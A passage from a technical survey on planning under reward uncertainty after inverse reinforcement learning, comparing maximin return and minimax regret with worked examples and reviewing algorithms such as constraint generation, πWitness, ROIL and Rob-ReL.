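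The guarantee for Rob-ReL requires some reward to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. With demonstrations, this is possible only if the model allows the expert a positive shortfall, because no shortfall can be less than zero. The algorithm also stores a separate reward for every state, action and step, so it does not scale to large tasks.

Enlarging the feasible set makes a planner somewhat more cautious. With Δ = 0.1, the largest regret of x rises from 0.5 to 0.55, under the reward (0.9, 0, 1). The effect can be much larger if states that are rare in the source environment are common in the target. As with AceIRL, a reward error in a state that is almost unreachable in the source barely affects the result there but can greatly change returns in the target.

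Planning for a new environment is also harder than the comparison that Rob-ReL makes. The difference in return between two fixed policies is linear in the reward, so its extremes over a convex set are easy to find. Regret instead compares the chosen policy with the best policy for each reward, and that best policy changes with the reward.

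## What does it mean to plan for the worst reward in the set?

A planner with a feasible set still needs a rule for choosing a policy, because the policy with the highest return under one feasible reward may have a low return under another. Two rules guard against the worst case. Here J^π(r) is the return of policy π in the target environment under reward r, and J*(r) is the best return any policy can achieve there under r.

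- Maximin return chooses the policy whose lowest return over the feasible set is highest: max over π of min over r of J^π(r).
- Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set is smallest: min over π of max over r of J*(r) − J^π(r).

Huang, Wu and colleagues use maximin return in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018). Lazzati and Metelli's paper on reward centroids also formulates minimax regret for a target environment that adds a cost limit. The planner then chooses only among policies that respect the limit, and regret is measured against the best such policy.

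Maximin and minimax regret differ in how they treat a reward under which no policy earns much. Such a reward lowers every policy's worst return, so it can decide the maximin choice. It adds little to any policy's regret, because even the best policy earns little under it.

Maximin return and minimax regret also disagree about unfamiliar outcomes. Suppose the target offers A, worth between 0 and 1, and a new outcome D that the source never offered, worth between −1 and 1. Maximin return always chooses A, because D could be worth −1. Minimax regret chooses D with probability 1/3. An agent that never chooses D has a regret of 1 if A is worth 0 and D is worth 1, while an agent that always chooses D has a regret of 2 if A is worth 1 and D is worth −1. Choosing D a third of the time limits the expected regret to 2/3 in both cases. Huang and colleagues want an agent that stays safe when the target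 contains features missing from the source, and maximin return suits that aim better.

### Solving the running example

Maximin return gives no guidance in the running example. The all-zero reward is feasible, so every policy's lowest return is 0. The rule even ranks y equal to x, although no feasible reward gives y a higher return than x.

Minimax regret does give an answer. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, because J*(r) is the largest of several linear functions and J^π(r) is linear. A convex function on the pyramid reaches its maximum at a corner, so we only need to check the five corners. Moving probability from y to x never increases regret, so we can leave y out. Let the policy play x with probability p and z otherwise:

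| Corner (a, b, c) | Best return | Return of x | Return of z | Regret of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 0 | (1 − p)/2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | ½ | 1 | p/2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As p rises, the regret under (1, 1, 0) falls and the regret under (1, 0, 1) rises. At p = 2/3 both equal 1/3, and no other corner gives higher regret. The minimax regret policy therefore plays x with probability 2/3 and z with probability 1/3, and its regret is at most 1/3 under every feasible reward.

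Without randomising, the best choice is x, whose largest regret is 1/2. A planner that optimises an arbitrary feasible reward can do worse. If it adopts (1, 0, 1), it plays z, and its regret is 1 if the expert's reward is actually (1, 1, 0).

Randomising helps because the expert's reward does not depend on the agent's draw, and no single reward is worst for both x and z. The limit of 1/3 applies to the average loss over draws. Under (1, 1, 0), the agent loses nothing with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3.

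### The bound on rewards affects the decision

The tie under maximin return comes from the bound on the rewards, not from the expert's choice. Suppose instead that the entries must be non-negative and sum to 1. The feasible set then has corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The mixture returns p/2 at the first two, ½ − p/4 at (½, 0, ½) and 1/3 at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The worst-case return is highest at p = 2/3, where all four returns equal 1/3.

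Maximin return now selects the same mixture as minimax regret and guarantees a return of 1/3. The rules agree because the best achievable return is 1/2 at every corner except (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where all policies do equally well. When the best return is the same under every reward that distinguishes between policies, a policy's regret among those rewards is highest where its return is lowest.

Other bounds lead to other decisions:

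| Bound on the rewards | Maximin return plays | Guaranteed return | Minimax regret plays | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry from 0 to 1 | Anything | 0 | x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Non-negative entries that sum to 1 | x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | 1/3 | x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Entries from 0 to 1, with a = 1 | Always x | 1/2 | x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | 1/3 |
| a and b from 0 to 1, c from −1 to 1 | x or y, never z | 0 | x with 4/5, z with 1/5 | 2/5 |

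Minimax regret is steadier here because it gives the same policy under all three bounds that treat B and C alike, while maximin return gives three different policies. But the minimax regret policy also changes once C may be harmful rather than merely worthless. We cannot tell from the demonstrations whether to allow for that possibility, because an expert who prefers A would reject C in either case. The bound is an assumption about how much could be at stake, and it has to come from knowledge of the task.

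The regrets in the table are also not comparable across bounds. The regret of 1/6 for rewards that sum to 1 does not mean less risk than a regret of 1/3, because requiring rewards to sum to 1 only halves rewards such as (1, 1, 0).

Dropping the bound does not avoid the choice. If the expert is optimal, any positive regret can then be scaled up without limit, so minimax regret can only distinguish policies that are optimal under every feasible reward from those that are not. Often no policy is optimal under every feasible reward.

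Maximizing the worst-case return also fails. A constant reward of −k is feasible for every k > 0, whatever the expert does, so if rewards have no lower limit, every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity.

### When the environment stays the same

In the source environment, copying an optimal expert has zero regret under every feasible reward, so it is optimal for minimax regret. It also solves the maximin problem, because no policy beats the expert under any feasible reward. But the maximin problem may have other solutions. If rewards sum to 1 in the running example, choosing A, B and C with equal probability returns 1/3 under every reward. Always choosing A also has a lowest return of 1/3, under (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The two policies therefore tie on maximin return, even though the uniform choice has a regret of 2/3 under (1, 0, 0).

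Apprenticeship learning is a worst-case method for this unchanged setting. In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli observe that several imitation algorithms look for the policy π that minimises

max over r in a chosen class of J^E(r) − J^π(r),

where J^E(r) is the expert's return and both returns refer to the source environment. The class might contain all weighted sums of known features. It can include rewards that the demonstrations rule out, and the standard of comparison is the expert, not the best possible policy.

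Abbeel and Ng's method fits this description. With linear rewards, a policy's return is a weighted sum of its feature totals, where each total is the discounted amount of that feature the policy collects. If the learner's vector of totals is within distance ε of the expert's, the two returns differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1, including the expert's own.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game between the learner and an opponent who picks the reward. They also guarantee a policy nearly as good as the expert's, but theirs may be substantially better than the expert's because their weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so collecting more of a feature never lowers the return. If some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does, it earns more under all the allowed weights. Their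 method works even without an expert, in which case the term J^E(r) drops out and the objective becomes maximin return over all the allowed weights.

The more recent *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* describes a method similar to Syed and Schapire's for questions with several correct answers, where the learner sees one correct answer to each training question. The method assumes that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a limited class, but makes no such assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Methods that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated answers can fail in this setting.

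### Matching the expert or planning for the worst reward

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show how their goal differs from that of apprenticeship learning. An agent can take a top route or a bottom route, and the reward is one of two basic rewards or a weighted average of them. The expert takes the top route. Its return is allowed to fall short of the best return by up to 25, so all these rewards are feasible.

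| Route | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Lowest return | Largest shortfall from the expert | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (the expert's) | 100 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

With apprenticeship learning, the agent takes the top route, because the bottom route does worse than the expert under reward 1. With maximin return, it takes the bottom route, which guarantees a return of 90. With minimax regret, it also takes the bottom route if it must commit to one. If it can randomise, it takes the top route with probability 1/3, which lowers the largest regret from 10 to about 6.7.

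The disagreement depends on allowing for a suboptimal expert. If the expert were known to be optimal, only averages that give reward 1 a weight of at least 2/3 would be feasible. The top route would then never earn less than the bottom one, and copying the expert would have zero regret.

Comparing a policy with the expert is less useful once the environment changes. In the running example, the expert earns a in the source. The policy that minimises the largest value of a − J^π(r) in the target always plays x. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), every policy falls at least ½ short of the expert, and only always playing x falls short by exactly ½. This criterion penalises the mixture for failing to match a return that no policy in the target can reach. Regret avoids this by comparing the policy with the best one available in the target.

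Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also apply minimax regret to imitation. They worry that a reward can fit the demonstrations well and still not capture the goal of the task, so they keep every reward under which the expert does well, though not necessarily best. They then look for a policy that is acceptable under all of these rewards, even if it isn't optimal.

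A reward is task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. Suppose there are N acceptable policies and the set contains at least one task-aligned reward. If, under each reward in the set, fewer than N policies do at least as well as the chosen policy, then the chosen policy is acceptable. An unacceptable policy would earn less than all N acceptable policies under the task-aligned reward, which would violate the condition.

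It is hard to decide how well the expert must do under a reward for that reward to stay in the set. A strict requirement may exclude every task-aligned reward, while a loose one may leave a set in which no policy does well under every reward. Zhou and Li start with a small set and adjust its size based on how well the resulting policy performs, which requires a way to judge performance beyond the demonstrations.

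### Measuring what the data leave open

Lazzati and Metelli place these problems in a common framework in their paper on robustness. They define feedback as any information that confines the expert's reward to a set. It may be a demonstration, a preference between two trajectories, or a direct statement that, for example, one action's reward is 80% of a certain trajectory's return. When there are several pieces of feedback, the feasible set is the intersection of the sets they define.

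An application consists of a list of options and a loss for each option under each possible reward:

| Application | What the learner chooses | Loss if r is the expert's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A policy | Difference between its return and the demonstrated policy's return under r |
| Planning in a target environment | A policy | Its regret there under r |
| Comparing two policies | A number | Error in the estimated difference between their returns |
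| Learning a reward | A reward | Its distance from r |

The robust choice is the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. For planning, this is minimax regret.

Lazzati and Metelli call the largest loss that the robust choice could incur the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application. Without more information, no other choice can guarantee a smaller loss. In the running example, the expert's choice of A has an uninformativeness of 0 for acting in the source environment and 1/3 for acting in the target. If the observer also learned that the expert prefers B to C, x would be best under every remaining reward, and the uninformativeness for the target would drop to 0. If the uninformativeness is too high for the task, the planner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker kind of guarantee.

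Joar Skalse and colleagues earlier proposed a yes-or-no test instead, in which feedback is sufficient only if every feasible reward leads to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with three actions and two feasible rewards, (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0). The best action differs between the two rewards, so the feedback fails the test however small Δ is, even though always playing action 1 earns at most Δ less than the best action.

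A mixture does slightly better. Playing action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ) and action 2 otherwise limits the regret to Δ/(1 + Δ), which is about 0.09 when Δ = 0.1. The paper suggests equal probabilities, but these give a regret of ½ under (1, 0, 0).

The measure also shows how much an assumption about the expert contributes. If the expert in the running example may fall short of optimal by up to 0.1, the best policy in the target is still the mixture of x and z, but its largest regret rises from 0.333 to 0.367. Assuming an optimal expert gives the lower figure, but that guarantee can fail if the assumption is false. For example, the reward (0.9, 0, 1) makes the expert slightly suboptimal, and the mixture's regret under it is 0.367, above the guaranteed 0.333. Lazzati and Metelli accept some error of this kind if the stronger assumption seems realistic, but uninformativeness does not measure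 that error.

### Reporting a reward instead of a policy

When the learner has to output a reward, for instance because nobody yet knows what the reward will be used for, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set. This is the reward that minimises the largest distance to any member of the set. Most IRL methods return a member of the feasible set, but the centre can lie outside it.

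Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the distance between two points is the largest difference in any entry. The set consists of all weighted averages of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1). Each entry can be anything from −1 to 1, so the only point within distance 1 of every member is (0, 0, 0). But the entries of every member sum to at least 1, so (0, 0, 0) is not in the set.

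A reward can be close to every feasible reward without being useful for planning. In the running example, the centre under the same distance is (½, ½, ½), which is feasible but makes every policy optimal. For planning, the loss should be the regret of a policy that is optimal for the reported reward. If several policies are optimal, Lazzati and Metelli use the regret of the worst one.

The best reward to report can lie outside the feasible set under this loss as well. Suppose the feasible rewards for three actions are (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and their weighted averages. Action 3 has a regret of at most ½, while actions 1 and 2 can each have a regret of 1. But under every feasible reward, action 1 or action 2 is at least as good as action 3, so only a reward outside the set, such as (0, 0, 1), guarantees that a planner chooses action 3.

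How much a careful choice gains over an arbitrary feasible reward depends on the loss. If the loss is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, as an ordinary distance does, a careful choice can at best halve the worst-case error. Regret is not a distance in this sense, and the gain can be much larger. For example, in an unchanged environment, the learner can report a reward under which only the expert's policy is optimal, and the loss is zero. If the learner instead reports the all-zero reward, which is also feasible, the planner could lose the entire return.

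In the running example's target environment, reporting a reward gives a weaker guarantee than choosing a policy. A reward under which only x is optimal limits the regret to 1/2. Playing x two times out of three and z otherwise limits it to 1/3, but no reward, inside or outside the feasible set, makes this mixture the only optimal policy. A reward that makes the mixture optimal must make x and z equally good, and the planner could then always play z and risk a regret of 1. To get the guarantee of 1/3, the learner has to compute the policy itself.

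## How is a worst-case policy computed?

Both worst-case rules define a game in which the planner picks a policy for the target environment and an imagined opponent then picks a feasible reward. The opponent picks the reward that minimizes the policy's return under maximin return, or the one that maximizes its regret under minimax regret. The regret-maximizing reward is much harder to find.

A policy's return is linear in its occupancy measure for a fixed reward, and linear in the reward for a fixed policy. If the feasible set is convex and bounded, maximising the worst-case return is therefore a zero-sum game whose payoff is linear in each player's choice. For a small task with known dynamics, a single linear program solves this game. Linear inequalities describe the feasible set, so finding a given policy's lowest return is a linear program. Its dual is a maximisation with the same value,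 so we can combine it with the planner's maximisation over occupancy measures.

Under minimax regret, the opponent must maximise regret, which is convex in the reward, not linear, and can have many local maxima. Suppose the planner in the running example plays x with probability 0.9 and z otherwise. Under the reward (1, 1, 0) the regret is 0.1, and every small change within the feasible set lowers it. A search that changes the reward in small steps to increase regret would stop there and miss (1, 0, 1), where the regret is 0.45.

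The highest peak is always at a corner of the set, and the pyramid has only five corners. But if the reward for each state and action can independently be anything from 0 to 1, the set for a task with 10 states and 4 actions has 2⁴⁰ corners, about a trillion.

In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) prove that computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in its size. Some problems can still be easy, such as when the environment stays the same and the planner can copy an optimal expert.

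### Solving the maximin game with an ordinary planner

The single linear program needs a list of all states. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using an ordinary planner, meaning any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for a given reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with each weight between −1 and 1, and that the source and target environments share these features. They also assume that the expert's return is within a known ε of the best possible.

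The first step is to describe the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, which Huang and colleagues call the consistent-reward polytope. An ordinary planner, run in the source environment, provides the separation oracle described earlier for reward compatibility. The oracle either accepts candidate weights or returns an inequality that rules them out, so the polytope's inequalities don't need to be listed explicitly.

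The second step uses the ellipsoid method to find the lowest return of a given policy. The method encloses the region that may contain the answer in an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) and tests the ellipsoid's centre. If the oracle rejects the centre, its inequality cuts away at least half of the ellipsoid. If the centre passes, the method cuts away the rewards that give the policy a higher return than the centre does. In either case, it then draws a smaller ellipsoid around what remains and repeats.

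The third step searches for the policy. Each proposal consists of a vector of feature totals μ and a guaranteed return z, and the algorithm checks two things:

- Some policy in the target environment must achieve μ. The planner can find the policy that goes furthest in any direction of feature space, and a classical result in optimisation turns this ability into a separation oracle for the achievable vectors.
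- No consistent reward may give μ a return below z. The second step finds the worst reward w, and if μ · w is less than z, the inequality z ≤ μ · w rules out the proposal.

Suppose the rewards in the running example are non-negative and sum to 1, and the proposal is to play x with a guaranteed return of 0.4. The worst reward for x is (½, 0, ½), under which x returns only 0.25. The new inequality limits the guaranteed return to half the total probability of A and C. Further proposals lead to the mixture of x and z that guarantees 1/3.

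The agent must turn the feature totals from the search into a policy. While checking that these totals are achievable, the planner already found policies whose totals average to them. A linear program finds the weights for this average, and the agent uses them as probabilities to draw one of the policies before it starts. Huang and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time if the planner does. It is still slow in practice, because each step of one ellipsoid search requires running another.

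### Playing the game repeatedly

The second algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, replaces the outer search with T rounds of play. In each round, the planner adds up the reward weights the opponent has chosen so far, adds random noise, and finds the best policy for the total. The opponent adds up the feature totals of the planner's past policies, also with noise, and picks the reward consistent with the demonstrations that gives this total the lowest value. The noise keeps each side from reliably predicting and exploiting the other's next move. After the last round, the agent picks one of the T policies uniformly at random.

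In the running example, with rewards that sum to 1, the planner would end up playing x about twice as often as z. With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the lowest return of the final policy is below the best possible guarantee by at most

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ)) / √T.

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, and its constants are large. On a 50 × 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer. For ξ = 0.05, the bound at that point is about 450. If no feature total exceeds 1, returns lie between −25 and 25, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about this run.

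The planner can check how close the averaged policy is to optimal without relying on the constants. The policy's lowest return over the consistent rewards is a return the planner can guarantee. The highest return any policy achieves under the average of the opponent's rewards is an upper limit on what the planner could guarantee. If the two returns are close, the averaged policy is close to optimal.

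Large tasks usually have only an approximate planner, whose error varies from one reward to the next. The oracle may then accept two rewards but reject their average, so the set of rewards it accepts may not be convex. Huang and colleagues show that the method still works. If the planner's error is at most η, the expert is at most ε + η short of optimal under every accepted reward. Multiplying the reward by ε/(ε + η) reduces the shortfall to at most ε. This requires ε > 0, so it does not apply when the expert is assumed to be exactly optimal.

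The outer search would also work for minimax regret, because a policy's largest regret is a convex function of its occupancy measure. The second step is the obstacle, because the opponent would have to find the reward with the largest regret.

### Resetting the reward at every step

Dynamic programming solves ordinary planning problems one step at a time, working backwards from the end. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) apply it to regret by splitting a policy's regret into the loss from each action and letting the opponent choose new costs and dynamics after every action. They state that this method is exact if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the rest.

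Demonstrations make rewards depend on one another. In the running example, a must be at least as large as b and c. An opponent who sees the agent's draw before setting the reward can choose (1, 0, 1) after x and (1, 1, 0) after z. The mixture that limits regret to 1/3 against a fixed reward then has an average regret of 2/3, which is worse than always playing x.

Even when uncertainty is independent, the exactness result cannot hold for policies that randomise. Suppose each of two actions is worth 0 or 1, independently of the other. Tossing a coin between them limits expected regret to ½ when the reward is fixed in advance, but an opponent who sets the rewards after the toss can always make the regret 1. For dependent uncertainty, Rigter and colleagues offer a compromise in which the opponent must keep its choice for n steps. A larger n weakens the opponent but requires more computation.

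### Adding one bad reward at a time

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first presented in 2009), Regan and Boutilier assume the reward stays fixed throughout and search for the few rewards that matter. Their method, constraint generation, alternates between two problems. The master problem, a linear program, is to find the policy whose largest regret over a short list of rewards is as small as possible. The subproblem is to find the feasible reward that is worst for this policy, which the method then adds to the list.

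Starting with (1, 1, 0), the running example takes two rounds:

| Round | Rewards on the list | Policy | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret over the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | Always x | 0 | 1/2, under (1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | x with 2/3, z with 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The true minimax regret always lies between the values in the fourth and last columns. When the two values are equal, the policy is optimal. If the planner stops earlier, the difference between them limits how far the policy can be from optimal.

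The NP-hardness comes from the subproblem. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables record which action the opponent's policy takes in each state, so there is one for every state-action pair. On random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the gap between the two regrets shrank quickly in the early rounds. However, computing time grew so fast with the number of states that exact solutions were practical only for small problems. Computing maximin return took far less time because it needed only a pair of linear programs.

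An approximation drops the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1, which turns the subproblem into an ordinary linear program. In random tests, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average. With this approximation, Regan and Boutilier handled a problem with 90 states and 10 actions in under three seconds per computation. However, the approximation may miss the worst reward, so the computed regret can be too low. A planner that needs a guarantee would still have to bound the regret from above.

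### Listing the policies that could be best

The opponent's search is easier if we know which policies could be optimal in the target. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal under at least one feasible reward. Regret compares the chosen policy with an optimal one, so the opponent only needs to consider nondominated policies. For each one, a small linear program finds the feasible reward that gives it the largest advantage over the chosen policy. The largest of these advantages is the chosen policy's maximum regret.

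In the running example, only x and z matter, because y never beats x. Against the mixture with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the largest advantage of x is 1/3, under (1, 1, 0), and the largest advantage of z is also 1/3, under (1, 0, 1).

Xu and Mannor had already used nondominated policies in one large linear program. Regan and Boutilier tested this method on problems with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, where it took more than 100 seconds once there were over 1,000 nondominated policies. Constraint generation with the small linear programs was much faster than the large program, and took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

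An algorithm called πWitness builds the list. It starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary feasible reward. For each policy on the list, it tries changing one action in one state and looks for a feasible reward under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no change to any policy yields such a reward. The running time is polynomial in the size of the task and the length of the list, so minimax regret can also be computed in polynomial time whenever the list is short.

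The length of the list depends much more on the number of unknown reward values than on the number of states. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 to 64 states increased the average list from 3.5 to 11 policies. With 64 states throughout, Regan and Boutilier found the following averages over 20 random problems:

| Unknown reward values | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
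|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A worst-case policy is easier to compute when the rewards have few parameters, but this kind of restriction can make the estimated feasible set unstable, which may increase the estimation error.

A partial list of policies may be enough. If the best policy on the list is within ε of the optimum under every feasible reward, the computed regret is at most ε too low. Regan and Boutilier prove that the resulting policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the minimum. A tighter bound of ε also holds, because the computed minimax regret never exceeds the true minimum and the policy's actual largest regret is at most ε above the computed value. On problems with 256 states and six unknown reward values, 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took under two hours,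 and each later regret computation took less than half a second.

πWitness does not reveal ε for a partial list, so the planner cannot tell when to stop. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, solve this by dividing the feasible set into regions according to which listed policy is best. Within a region, the shortfall of that policy is a convex function of the reward, so the largest shortfall is at a corner of the region. Their algorithm checks these corners, adds the optimal policy for the worst one, and repeats until the largest shortfall is below a chosen limit. In the running example, a list containing only x has its largest shortfall, ½, at (1, 0, 1), so the algorithm adds z. In their tests, 500 policies reduced the largest shortfall to under 1% of its initial value. The region boundaries also create new corners, and the algorithm's speed advantage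 over πWitness narrowed as the number of unknown reward values grew.

In *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021) also build a list of policies, but for an agent that will learn the reward before it acts and can then choose from the list. They add a policy for the reward under which the best listed policy earns least. Finding that reward means minimising a convex function, which standard methods do easily. It is easy because they look for low returns instead of large shortfalls, and this ease does not carry over to an agent that has to commit to a policy without knowing the reward.

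### Bounding the difference between two policies

Rob-ReL, an algorithm by Lazzati and Metelli, estimates how much more one given policy returns than another. It avoids the hard search because both policies are fixed. It outputs a number rather than a policy, namely the midpoint between m and M, the smallest and largest differences in return that the feasible rewards allow.

To find m, the algorithm alternates between two small steps. It first changes the reward to lower the difference plus a penalty for each constraint that the reward violates. It then raises the penalties on violated constraints and lowers the others, though never below zero. For a demonstration, the constraint limits the expert's shortfall, so each step requires planning for the current reward in the source environment. The algorithm estimates m from the average of all the rewards it visits. To find M, it changes the reward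 to raise the difference instead, with the same constraints.

In the road experiment described earlier, the range from −0.62 to 1.02 left even the sign of the difference uncertain. Lazzati and Metelli used exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment did not test how much data the method needs. The theoretical bound, up to constants and logarithms, is SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) runs of each policy the method must estimate, where ξ is now the margin by which some reward satisfies every constraint. For the road's 12 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, with ε = ξ = 0.1, that is about a billion runs. The bound on the algorithm's own steps is about 26 billion before constants, while the experiment used 1,200. As with follow-the-perturbed-leader, the bounds establish polynomial growth but give little idea of how much data and computation the method needs in practice.

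Rob-ReL can help with planning because the upper end of its range is the largest advantage one policy could have over another. In the running example, z minus x ranges from −1 to ½. The upper end, ½, is the largest regret of always playing x. In a larger task, a planner could find a policy's largest regret by computing this upper end against every nondominated policy and taking the maximum. It would still need an outer search to find a better policy.

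### A reward set with few corners

Robust Offline Imitation Learning (*ROIL*; Doko, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a minimax regret problem tractable by choosing a convenient set of rewards. It learns from a fixed dataset of states and the expert's action in each. The method requires knowing the environment's dynamics, and the basic version assumes that the expert never randomises. The dataset need not reflect how often the expert visits each state, so a teacher could, for instance, show only difficult situations.

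ROIL treats every policy that agrees with the logged actions as a plausible expert. It then picks the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall from any plausible expert under any allowed reward. The allowed rewards are weighted sums of k features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

The opponent again maximises a convex function, so a worst-case reward lies at some corner of the reward set. With k features, this set has only 2k corners, each with a weight of 1 or −1 on a single feature. For 20 features that makes 40 corners, compared with about a million if each weight could independently range from −1 to 1. The algorithm solves one planning problem per corner, and a linear program then finds the policy. Doko and colleagues note that other common ways to bound the weights make the problem NP-hard.

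The shortcut works because basic ROIL does not use the expert's optimality to rule out rewards. Adding the feasible set's inequalities can create a huge number of corners. Suppose that 20 outcomes have non-negative rewards that sum to 1. The set of possible rewards has 20 corners. If an optimal expert chooses the first outcome, the set has 524,288 corners, one for each way to divide the total reward equally among the first outcome and any selection of the others.

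A variant, ROIL-P, does use near-optimality. It samples rewards at random and keeps the 10% that fit the expert best. This makes the policy less cautious, but the guarantee covers only the sampled rewards, and the expert's reward may not be among them.

If the dataset includes every state, only the expert's policy is plausible and ROIL recovers it exactly. Doko and colleagues show that methods which match the state frequencies in the data can fail even then. But a single missing state can substantially lower ROIL's return. In their example, one action in the first state leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the other leads to a state that gives −1. If the data cover only the two later states, ROIL chooses between the actions with equal probability. At a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 0, while the expert's is 9. The expert's visits to the good state would show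 which action is right, and an extension of ROIL can use this information if the dataset reflects the expert's own visits.

Doko and colleagues compared two kinds of data on a 40 × 40 grid. When the states came from the expert's own runs, LPAL, a linear-programming method that matches the expert's state frequencies, did very well. When a random policy chose the states and the expert supplied only the actions, LPAL did poorly however much data it had. ROIL and ROIL-P did well in both cases, although basic ROIL was quite cautious with small datasets. The researchers averaged results over ten runs and did not report computing times. They also kept the dynamics the same, so the results show robustness to a change in the mix of states but do not show how the method would perform in a target environment with new dynamics.

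## How cautious are worst-case policies, and what do the alternatives give up?

A worst-case policy gives up some return under many rewards to limit its loss under the most damaging ones. In the running example, suppose every reward in the pyramid is equally likely, so the average reward is (3/4, 3/8, 3/8). Always playing x returns 9/16 on average, while the minimax regret mixture, which plays x with probability 2/3 and z otherwise, returns 1/2. The mixture gives up 1/16 in average return and lowers the largest regret from 1/2 to 1/3.

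How much a worst-case policy gives up by being cautious depends on the size of the feasible reward set, whether the planner evaluates policies by return or regret, and the baseline it compares returns with.

### Where the caution comes from

A larger set weakens the guarantee, but it does not always make the agent more cautious. If the log contains no data on the expert's third option, the outer set contains every reward with a ≥ b. The worst reward for x is (0, 0, 1), and the worst for z is (1, 1, 0). The minimax-regret policy plays each action half the time, and its largest regret rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The agent now plays z more often, although it has less information about C.

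The choice between return and regret matters more when an outcome is unfamiliar. In the earlier example with a new outcome D, maximin return never chooses D, while minimax regret chooses it a third of the time. If all allowed values are equally likely, D is worth 0 on average and A is worth 1/2, so a planner that maximises the average never chooses D either. Minimax regret is the least cautious of the three rules here, and its average return is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

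The planner subtracts a baseline from a policy's return before it looks for the worst case. The baseline is zero for maximin return and the best achievable return for minimax regret. In the running example, using the expert's return in the source as the baseline instead makes the agent always play x.

### Terrain the expert never crossed

Huang and colleagues tested maximin return on terrain that was missing from the demonstrations. Their expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain, each with a penalty between 0 and 0.5 per step, to reach a goal with a reward of 10. The agent then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid in which a fifth type, coloured red, covered 20% of the cells.

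The maximin agent avoided all the red cells and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. A comparison agent knew the rewards of the four familiar terrain types and planned with a random guess between −1 and 0 for the reward of the red cells. Over 100 runs, it sometimes went straight through them. In a variant where 10% of moves went in a random direction, the maximin agent also kept away from the edges of red areas. It still slipped onto red cells occasionally, but much less often than the comparison agent.

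Huang and colleagues report how much of each path lay on each type of terrain, but not how much return the detours lose. Their discount factor of 0.95 allows a rough estimate. Suppose the agent is 20 steps from the goal, each familiar cell has reward −0.1, and avoiding one red cell adds two steps. If the red cell has reward w, the direct route returns about w + 0.5 more than the detour, where the 0.5 comes mainly from reaching the goal sooner. The detour therefore returns about 0.5 more than the direct route if w = −1, but about 0.4 less if the red cell is as harmless as the others (w = −0.1).

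The theory behind the method allows w to range from −1 to 1. Over that range, maximin return always takes the detour, while minimax regret crosses the red cell with probability 3/4. If red cells can't be better than neutral, minimax regret still crosses half the time. Minimax regret therefore avoids excessive caution, but it crosses possibly dangerous ground too often to be the agent Huang and colleagues set out to build.

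The second experiment allows a rough estimate of the return lost. The agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart and earned a reward of 1 per step. It lost 2 per step in a zone on the left of the track and gained an extra 2 per step in a zone on the right. One expert had practised with only the left zone present and stayed to the right of it. An agent that learned from this expert alone kept to a narrow strip and avoided both zones.

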